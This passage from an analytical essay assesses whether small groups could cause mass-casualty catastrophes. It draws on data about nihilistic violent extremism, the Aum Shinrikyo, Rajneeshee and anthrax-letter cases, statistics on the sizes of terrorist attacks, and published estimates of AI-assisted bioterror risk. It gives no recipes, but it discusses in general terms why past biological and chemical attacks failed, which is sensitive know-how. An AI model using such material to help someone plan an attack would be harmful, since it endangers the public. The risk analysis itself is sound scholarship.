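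The shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026 has the opposite problem. CBS News attributed the attack to what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremism. Clifford found that the 75-page manifesto the perpetrators appear to have written mentions nihilism only once, as a fault of modern society that people should fight. Both writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists, and they named their "group" after another one. Their choice of a mosque also suggests hatred of a particular group rather than of everyone. But accelerationists have a political goal and want society to collapse, so the attack arguably meets the FBI's definition even though the attackers rejected nihilism.

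### Is the category worth keeping?

Clifford wants the authorities to drop the term. He calls it an oxymoron because a nihilist believes that nothing has a purpose, while the official definition requires extremists to have goals. This is the less important part of his case, because a badly chosen name can still refer to a real group. Guinea pigs, for example, are neither pigs nor from Guinea.

His stronger argument is that the label does not describe a single group. People who blackmail children for status and people who want a white supremacist revolution differ in their aims, methods and victims, but are grouped together because they use the same chat platforms. He would move No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult to the existing category of racially motivated extremism, and stop calling 764 extremist. He argues that treating sextortion as terrorism takes analysts away from other threats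 and gives 764 members the notoriety they want. The FBI partly agrees about motives. It has cautioned that some people in these networks act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging, and says investigators judge each case individually.

Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism, believe that nihilistic violence is real but that the government has defined it badly. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, they describe a 15-year-old girl who killed two people at her Wisconsin school in December 2024. She called humanity "filth" in a manifesto that contained no sign of a political motive. A 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed several girls at his school wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". ISD linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to nihilistic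 subcultures, and found that these incidents caused twice as many deaths as ideological attacks did. These killings are hard to dismiss as a mistake in labelling, though the figures cover only one year and a small number of incidents.

The ISD analysts object to each part of the official definition. It requires a political or similar goal, which these killers lack. It also requires hatred of society, which white supremacists and jihadists share, and a wish for collapse, which is accelerationism. In their view, the FBI therefore misses many nihilistic killers and counts people like Casap as nihilistic, though his motive was white supremacist.

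They also think officials were wrong to call the Palm Springs bomber nihilistic, since he acted on a moral theory and had derided nihilists as "sociopathic". Ware, who is sympathetic to the label, calls the bombing perhaps the purest nihilistic attack so far. When specialists disagree this much about a leading example, investigators probably can't learn much about motive from the label.

The case for keeping the label is mainly practical. Officials had struggled for years with attackers who borrowed from several ideologies or had none. In Britain, people with "no ideology" were the largest group referred to the government's prevention programme in the year to March 2024, even before the Southport stabbings that year raised the same problem. Just Security's May 2025 article argues that a common term lets police and intelligence offices talk about the same thing. Ware adds that the term makes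 the authorities treat this violence as a serious and organised threat, when they used to write it off as "meaningless" mass murder. The label might also change how they respond. Many of these offenders are suicidal, so Ware suggests that suicide prevention could double as counterterrorism.

Even supporters of the label worry that it can hide racism. The May 2025 article considers the 764 network largely neo-Nazi in outlook, but notes that the Justice Department did not mention neo-Nazism when announcing the arrest of two of its alleged leaders. Klippenstein suspected that officials had invented the term to draw attention away from the far right. The article calls that overstated because the idea had been developing for a long time, but concedes that Casap probably belonged in the racial category.

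Researchers elsewhere have not agreed on a definition, and Europol, the EU's police agency, acknowledged in 2026 that the EU had not either. PERIL takes a middle position, counting offenders who hold an ideology if they would act whether or not doing so helped any movement succeed. In practice, it includes any case with a documented link to a known group such as 764 or No Lives Matter, provided the case also led to charges, a court protection order or an attack. Its numbers therefore include some people whom Clifford would call ordinary neo-Nazis or ordinary criminals.

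The official category is too broad for judging who might attempt a mass-casualty attack. It includes people who blackmail children for status, who have no obvious use for a weapon that kills thousands, and neo-Nazi accelerationists, who need their own side to survive the attack. The school attackers come closest to wanting to kill people in general, but no one has published how many of the 1,474 cases concern people like them.

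### Weapons, skill and deaths per attack

The attacks have mostly been small. PERIL lists 210 plots and attacks in 33 countries from 2014 to 16 November 2026. Perpetrators carried out 108 of them, killing 228 people and injuring 719, or about two deaths and seven injuries per attack. A few attacks may have been much worse than this average, but PERIL's brief does not give the deaths in each one. Schools were the target in 146 of the 210 cases.

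The brief has no breakdown by weapon either. In the individual cases, attackers have mostly used guns and knives. A 14-year-old from Oregon planned to combine explosives with a shooting at a shopping mall in Washington state, but the FBI intervened after the teenager shared the plan in online chats. Marc-André Argentino, a researcher whom Sherman quotes, says that these networks share "bite sized" advice on simple methods such as knife attacks and vehicle ramming. He says they aim to cause many low-effort, chaotic events that take more work for the authorities to deal with than for the attackers to carry out.

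PERIL's figures also don't cover planning time. Casap's plot took a few months, from late 2024 to the murders in February 2025. The Minneapolis attacker brooded for years, but brooding doesn't require the patience that months of technical work would.

Few of these offenders probably had any scientific training. The median age in PERIL's data is 18 in the United States and 16 elsewhere, so about half were still of school age. Casap mistook a swindler for a weapons dealer. Authorities stopped 49 per cent of the plots, which suggests that many of the plotters were bad at keeping secrets. These offenders resemble the person Amodei has in mind, who wants to kill but does not know how, although he imagines someone who would follow an AI model's coaching for weeks or months.

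Many of these people also expect to die, which weakens one of Amodei's reasons for thinking they might avoid biological weapons, the danger of infecting themselves. In 131 of the 210 cases, PERIL found that the perpetrator had praised or copied an earlier attacker, and 88 cited Columbine. A teenager who wants to be the next Columbine shooter wants to attack a school with a gun, and so has no interest in making a weapon in a laboratory. But if someone ever became famous for killing by other means, imitators could copy that method too.

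PERIL's brief gives no figures on interest in CBRN weapons, and the lab's case tracker would show little of it because the tracker leaves out online talk that leads to neither prosecution nor violence. For example, a teenager who asked a chat group about nerve agents and then lost interest would not appear in it.

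## What happened when small groups tried to use weapons of mass destruction?

Small groups have seldom tried to use weapons of mass destruction, and those that did killed far fewer people than the deadliest bombers and hijackers. The most determined was Aum Shinrikyo. Reader (2012) writes in *Globally Aum* that security services and policymakers still treat it as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism. The annotated bibliography *CBRN Annotated Bib* notes that both sceptics and worriers cite the case. Sceptics point to how much trouble the sect had despite its resources, while worriers reply that it still managed a chemical attack.

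### Aum Shinrikyo

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist and masseur, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and eventually that they should hasten it. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes the last change to the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the sect set up laboratories for biological weapons that spring and released their first product in Tokyo to punish the electorate. The release doesn't seem to have made anyone ill.

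Members had already started killing by then. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The dead man's best friend lost faith and tried to leave, so members killed him. Later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier. Each crime also made leaving harder for the dozen or so people in the inner circle, who were all implicated. The inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often apparently without knowing what the facilities were for.

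By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, though part of its effort went into fantasies. Members took an interest in plasma guns and in mirrors several miles wide that would float in space, and they bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. The biological programme was more serious. Its head, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. From 1990 to 1993 the sect made tonnes of material and released it repeatedly, but the releases are not known to have harmed anyone. Bleek's best guess is that the sect never had a working agent.

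The chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. Police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains and injured thousands. The death toll from the subway attack rose from 13 to 14 in March 2020, when a woman whom the gas had left with severe brain damage died, and some writers still use the older figure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the attack would have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the sect had carried out its original plan.

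### Why so much money achieved so little

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of these programmes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team began interviewing senior members of the sect in a Tokyo prison in 2008, according to Fox News' *Study*. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the weapons that had killed people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the difficulties the sect encountered, many of which came from the way Asahara ran it.

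One difficulty was practical skill, as Endo was a virologist but his programme worked with bacteria. Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This may largely explain why the sect's chemical weapons killed people and its biological ones did not.

The leaders also had little idea how badly the projects were going. They ran the projects themselves, down to driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. One member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Mice exposed to the liquid were also fine, but the sect released it anyway.

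Asahara set much of the timetable on a whim, and the sect rarely gave technical problems the attention they needed. Secrecy caused further delays. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the sect assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, even though the police did not know they existed. The subway attack was a rushed attempt to prevent a raid.

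Better policing might have stopped the sect sooner. Neighbours once complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance raining down near one of the sect's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be far harder than many had claimed, and that cults may be the worst kind of organisation to attempt it, since paranoia and fantasy ruin scientific judgement. After his failures, Aum's leader, Asahara, decided that American officials had deliberately exaggerated the danger to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

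Danzig's team took the case as a warning. In announcing the study, CNAS (2011) quoted its comparison of such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty but some are loaded. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation wrote in Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011) that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart". Both points are fair, but neither shows how likely such a group is to succeed.

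Bleek's account supports Rosenau on biological weapons. Correcting one mistake would probably not have been enough for a successful attack, because the sect faced several other obstacles. The chemical programme is less reassuring, since the sect made many mistakes there too and still killed about 20 people.

### The Rajneeshees and the anthrax letters

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated food at restaurants in the nearby town of The Dalles. They made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. The poisonings were a trial run for a plan to keep local voters at home on election day so that the group's own candidates could win control of the county. The group abandoned the plan before the election. Health investigators blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The group's responsibility became known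 a year later, when Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them.

The Rajneeshees harmed far more people with a biological agent than Aum did, and spent much less money. But they were trying to win a county election, and a massacre would not have helped them. Their success shows that a small group can make many people sick, but that ability falls far short of being able to kill them.

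In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

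Ivins's guilt is open to doubt. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the case against Ivins but could not on its own establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues also doubted that he could have done the work unnoticed.

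If the FBI was right, an insider carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, and his job had given him the experience and access that Aum lacked. Some of his letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. The five deaths may therefore understate what such a person could have done.

### Bombs, lorries and airliners

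Attackers with familiar weapons, or with ordinary machines, have killed many more people.

| Attack | Means | Deaths, excluding attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, 1984 | Contaminated food | 0 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological agent sent by post | 5 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Nerve agent | 14 |
| Nice, 2016 | Lorry driven into a crowd | 86 |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | Airliner crashed by its co-pilot | 149 |
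| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 |
| Sinjar, Iraq, 2007 | Several truck bombs | About 500 |
| September 11, 2001 | Hijacked airliners | Nearly 3,000 |

Timothy McVeigh bombed Oklahoma City a month after the Tokyo attack. He had very little help and killed twelve times as many people as Aum had on the subway. The official US commission estimated that the September 11 plot cost Al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, which is less than Aum spent on weapons that mostly failed. Anyone who simply wanted to kill many people had good reason to avoid unconventional weapons.

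The Germanwings crash is the odd case in the table because it had no known political motive, so most definitions of terrorism would exclude it. On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot on a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. He had suffered from depression and had hidden from the airline that doctors considered him unfit to work.

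Lubitz did not have to build a weapon, recruit anyone or keep a plot secret for years. The September 11 hijackers had to take flying lessons and seize their aircraft by force, but Lubitz's employer had trained him and put him at the controls. The need for skill is a barrier to outsiders, but it does not stop a trusted person who is already trained. The passengers' safety depended on Lubitz not wanting to kill them. If Ivins was guilty, his victims' safety depended on his intentions in the same way.

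### What the incident databases record

After the Tokyo attack, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with CBRN weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About 25 years later, no terrorist attack with such a weapon had killed as many people as McVeigh's truck bomb.

Biological attacks are especially rare. Derrick Tin and colleagues found 33 in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019, which together killed nine people and injured 806. The Rajneeshees caused more than 90 per cent of those injuries. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The counts presumably differ because they use different definitions of an attack.

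Chemical attacks have been more common, and most have been crude. Islamic State, which controlled cities and had trained scientists, used chemical weapons dozens of times in Iraq and Syria, but its guns and bombs killed far more people. No group outside a government has detonated a nuclear weapon.

These counts depend heavily on what researchers include. POICN, a University of Maryland database of CBRN incidents, covers plots and attempts to obtain materials as well as attacks, so its total doesn't show how often people were hurt. Some attacks are probably missing from every database. The Rajneeshee poisonings were mistaken for ordinary food poisoning for a year, and the authorities did not notice Aum's first biological releases.

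Batalis also compares biology with computer security, where researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks. She says that with so few biological cases, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

### How unusual was September 11?

The sizes of terrorist attacks are what statisticians call heavy-tailed. Most attacks are small, but a few are so large that they make up much of the total. Fortunes and earthquakes follow the same pattern, unlike human heights, where even the tallest person is only a few times as tall as the shortest. In heavy-tailed data, the largest case so far is a bad guide to how large the next one could be.

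Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to study whether September 11 was a freak event or reasonably likely given the other attacks. It killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack, the Sinjar bombings.

They removed September 11 from the data and looked at attacks that killed at least ten people. A power law fitted these well. Under a power law with the exponent they found, the probability that an attack kills exactly *x* people is proportional to *x*^−2.4, so the probability that it kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−1.4. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are then about 25 times as rare as attacks that kill at least ten. This is a slow decline compared with a bell curve, which heights roughly follow. If attack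 sizes followed a bell curve, an attack six times as large as any other would be practically impossible.

Adding or removing a few large attacks can change the fitted curve considerably. To allow for this, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record, fitted the curve to each and averaged the results. In one version, each deadly attack had a probability of about 0.000027 of killing at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. The probability that at least one of 13,274 attacks would be that deadly is 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 30 per cent.

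Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave 11 and 19 per cent. Letting the data determine where the power law begins gave 35 per cent. The published estimate is therefore 11 to 35 per cent, but each figure has its own margin of error, and together the 90 per cent intervals run from 6 to 67 per cent. Even 6 per cent is too high for September 11 to count as a fluke. Using only data up to 1998 gave a similar result, so a statistician could have made much the same estimate three years before the attack.

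Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021 if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. With 10,000 a year, the chance rose to between 64 and 94 per cent. No such attack happened. The closest was probably in June 2014, when Islamic State murdered well over a thousand captured recruits near Tikrit in Iraq. The absence of such an attack fits the lower forecast well and counts slightly against the higher one, although one decade provides little evidence.

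Other statisticians questioned the assumptions behind Clauset and Woodard's method. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports a debate over how to model rare events and whether attacks are independent of one another, as the method requires. Sometimes they are not, because attackers copy earlier attacks. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to predicting rare events from past records alone. Clauset and Woodard partly agree. Their method assumes that the process that produces attacks stays the same, which they call unlikely in the long term, partly because technology changes.

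That assumption matters most for attacks much larger than any in the data. Extending the power law to a million deaths gives a probability of roughly one in 140 million per deadly attack, or one such attack every 70,000 years at 2,000 attacks a year. This figure is nearly meaningless because the curve is based mostly on attacks with explosives, fires and guns, none of which can spread the way a contagious disease does. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been so rare at every size that they barely affect the estimate.

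### Was missing skill the obstacle?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who both study weapons programmes, explain past failures mainly by the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared Aum with government programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. Governments with plenty of money and detailed written procedures still needed years to get results. The necessary skill often belonged to a team that had worked together for a long time, and much of it was lost when the team broke up. Secrecy added to the difficulty by keeping people from sharing what they had learned. Hiring one expert, as Aum in effect did with Endo, would not solve this problem.

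In 2002 American scientists announced that they had built a virus from its published genetic sequence, and some commentators concluded that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel interviewed the scientists for *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and found that they had depended on practical skills learned from one another in the lab, which their published paper did not convey.

This explanation fits Aum well. The sect lacked skill, but it also had a paranoid leader, managers who lied to him and a habit of abandoning projects, and there is no way to test which of these mattered most. Skills that once took years to learn can also become routine as equipment improves, and laboratory tests with novices can show whether AI advice makes up for some of the skills they still lack.

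There are also very few failures to learn from. Bleek knows of only two groups or individuals outside government who tried to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol, or to use anthrax, namely Aum and the sender of the letters. If both were trying to kill thousands and each had an even chance of succeeding, both would still fail a quarter of the time. So the record rules out little beyond the idea that such attacks are easy for anyone who tries. Aum also kept going after repeated failures, and a saner group with the same persistence might learn more from its mistakes.

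Lack of skill can't explain why trained people don't attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), the blogger jefftk, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, thinks that past death tolls are a poor guide to the future, and not only because tools will improve. Someone who wanted humanity gone for the sake of animals or nature would see no point in killing a few thousand people and would wait for a weapon that could kill everyone. That is possible, but the record of past attacks can't show whether such people exist, because they would not have attacked yet. The groups known to have wanted destruction on a vast scale, such as Aum and RISE, did not wait for a weapon capable of it.

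## How does the argument for small-group catastrophe work, and how many people would it take?

The argument that a small group could cause a catastrophe starts from the claim that a few people would kill on a vast scale if they could. Technology keeps increasing the number of people who could, and if that number keeps growing, someone will eventually be both able and willing. This reasoning does not depend on the record of past attacks.

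Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought this idea to a wide audience in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies would not require rare raw materials or secret information, so individuals and small groups could do immense damage with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and suggested giving up whole areas of technology. Amodei, who read the article when it came out and says it affected him deeply, thinks that goes too far but shares the worry.

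### A bet on a million victims

The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, bet $1,000 that by 2020 "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people", according to Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, which quotes Rees's book *Our Final Hour* (2003). By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400 and on slightly different terms. To win, Rees needed a million "casualties", a word that usually includes the sick and injured, from a single event within six months.

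Covid-19 then killed well over a million people in the second half of 2020. Neither man treated it as an attack, but an escape from a laboratory would have counted as bioerror. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who believes the leak happened, checked the list in December 2024 and found no agency that had done so. That month Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, referred to "my winning the bet" and added that this did not settle the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 0.6, so he thought it slightly more likely than not that Rees had been right.

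The bet combined attacks with accidents, so it was a poor test of the danger from terrorists, but Rees's reasons for making it are more useful. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he worried about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. No such attack came. Either far fewer people had the ability than he expected, or hardly any of those who had it wanted to use it.

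### Easy nukes

The most careful version of the argument is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

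Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

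If a government banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would guess. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Police could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Law and order then collapse completely or, in his more hopeful version, the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity.

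Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three parts:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly all serious crimes before they happen.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems that countries have to solve together.
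- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more harm one attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still qualify. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably escape, so this might not be a Type-1 vulnerability. But if the same team could use that year to make a disease that kills billions from a single release, the technology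 would qualify.

The number of attackers needed therefore depends on the weapon. Hundreds of people would have to use easy nukes to ruin civilisation, though they would not need to know one another or agree on anything. One group would be enough if it used a sufficiently contagious and deadly disease.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also discusses very close surveillance of everyone as a possible remedy, which explains much of the attention his article has received.

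In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach a technology that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He sees many possible positions between the two hypotheses. One argument for a friendly world is that if destruction were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that accidents are random, while a person who understands the science can search for dangerous possibilities.

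He illustrates this with a planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones, and they would have good reason to feel safe. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who learned enough could set the whole surface alight. The example is a good reason not to treat a lack of known dangers as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that Earth has a similar hidden danger.

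### Putting numbers in

The argument becomes easier to check as a formula:

*Expected attacks per year = people with access × fraction willing × fraction of those who persist and succeed*

The chance of at least one successful attack in *T* years is then 1 − exp(−rate × *T*), where the rate is the expected number of successful attacks per year and exp(−rate × *T*) is the chance of none. This is the standard formula for events that occur independently and at a steady average rate, called a Poisson process. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same process to study catastrophes involving AI, and adds a second random quantity for the damage each event does. The formula above leaves damage out, so an "attack" has to mean one above some chosen size.

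Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people have access to a dangerous technology. If one in a million is willing to use it in any given year, ten people try each year. If one in 100 of those attempts succeeds, there are on average 0.1 successful attacks a year, and the chance of at least one over a decade is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 per cent. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. The table shows the ten-year chance for other combinations.

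| Fraction willing each year | 1 in 100 succeeds | 1 in 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | About 10% |
| 1 in a million | About 63% | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1% | About 0.01% |

Nobody has measured either fraction, and every figure in the table would seem plausible to someone. If the rate is above zero, an attack will happen sooner or later, but at 0.001 attacks a year the average wait is a thousand years.

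The example also assumes that ten new people become willing every year. If the same ten people stayed willing all decade and each tried only once, there would be ten attempts instead of a hundred, and the chance would be about 10 per cent. Bostrom expects more people to think of an attack once somebody has carried one out, so attacks would come in clusters. If the average number of attacks stays the same, clustering makes a decade with no attacks more likely, but it also makes further attacks more likely in a decade that has one.

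Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, has tried to replace the invented numbers with estimates. His paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) considers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to try. He guesses that a fifth of them could make a known virus, and that two-thirds of those could overcome the practical obstacles outside a proper laboratory, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, there would be 0.006 attacks a year, or about one every 170 years. Including science graduates without a doctorate and everyone else raises that rate by a little less than half.

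Righetti thinks one in five such releases would grow into an epidemic, and he puts the overall chance of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If AI helped with planning and enabled an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus, and nobody added new safeguards, his estimate would rise to about 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Over ten years under those conditions, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 10 per cent, with a range from 1.5 to 74 per cent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work, and their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1 per cent a year without the AI help and 0.6 per cent with it.

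These figures are more useful than the invented ones because a critic can see which to dispute. But Righetti acknowledges that they are still mostly judgements, and he expects the fraction of people willing to carry out an attack to be especially hard to estimate.

### How many people are willing?

The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues have used surveys to study what they call a "need for chaos", asking people how far they agree with statements such as that society should be burned to the ground. The scale may be good for explaining why some people share hostile political rumours, which was its purpose, but it is a poor measure of willingness to kill. Agreeing with a statement takes no effort or risk, and many people who say they want to burn everything down mean that they are fed up with politicians.

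Even a survey that asked directly about mass murder could not detect a group this small. If one person in a million is willing to commit it, a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly include none of them. If one respondent in 1,000 is joking or ticks the wrong box, about five people in the sample will appear willing when they are not.

How people use the means they already have is better evidence. Anyone with a car can drive it into a crowd, and if many people wanted to kill strangers, such attacks would happen daily in every large city. Airline pilots have the training and opportunity to kill everyone on board a plane, yet very few have deliberately crashed one, as Andreas Lubitz did. The fraction of people willing to commit mass murder must therefore be small, but the risk depends on its exact size.

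The rarity of attacks by trained biologists is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Righetti guesses that about 20,000 people could make and release a dangerous virus. If that was true for the past ten years and none of them tried, there have been 200,000 person-years without an attempt. But even if 15 in a million had been willing to try each year, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. The record is therefore strong evidence only against rates above about 15 in a million, at which the argument would already be very alarming, and it cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

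The record is also incomplete. Righetti reports that public sources list about eight American incidents this century involving one plant toxin, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to thought the real number was more than ten a year.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people whom no threat of punishment would deter from mass destruction. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He has no count to support this estimate, but argues that in a world population so large and varied, some people will do almost anything out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He compares them to malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom, but concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

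Righetti tried several methods. Counting past cases in which a science graduate might have chosen a contagious weapon gave about 0.01 people per million a year. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents gave about 0.1. Multiplying the number of people who hold extreme beliefs by the share of believers who turn violent gave between 0.00002 and 0.01, which he treats as a minimum. The specialists and forecasters he surveyed gave estimates as high as 100, which made him wonder whether some of them had misread the question. The highest of these figures is five million times the lowest.

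Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to carry out mass killing would reduce the risk from a Type-1 vulnerability by only 5 or 10 per cent. He is considering technologies that an average person could use, so there would be thousands of willing and able people, and the outcome would depend on how many of them it takes to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would prevent devastation in only about 5 per cent of cases. When attacks are very unlikely, however, halving the number of willing people would at least halve the risk. Persuading people not to want to kill is therefore more valuable while the weapons are still difficult to make.

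In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) says he thinks writers on this subject have assumed that people who want to cause a catastrophe will be able to. He criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100 at one in 30. Ord argued that as biotechnology spreads, someone who wants to kill everyone will eventually be able to use it, and gave Aum Shinrikyo as his best example. Thorstad replies that this addresses only motive. Ord also needed to show that biotechnology would soon enable such people to destroy humanity, and in Thorstad's view he only asked what would happen if it did. Thorstad also denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. He cites specialists who expected any biological attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios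 suggest.

This is a strong objection to Ord's figure, because Aum's leaders expected their own followers to survive and killing everyone is far harder than starting an epidemic. The objection is weaker against Righetti or Amodei, who are worried about thousands or millions of deaths. An attack on that scale is easier to carry out, and the pool of possible attackers is larger because they don't need to want to kill everyone. The specialists Thorstad cites also wrote years before AI models could give anyone technical advice.

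### Do skill and malice go together?

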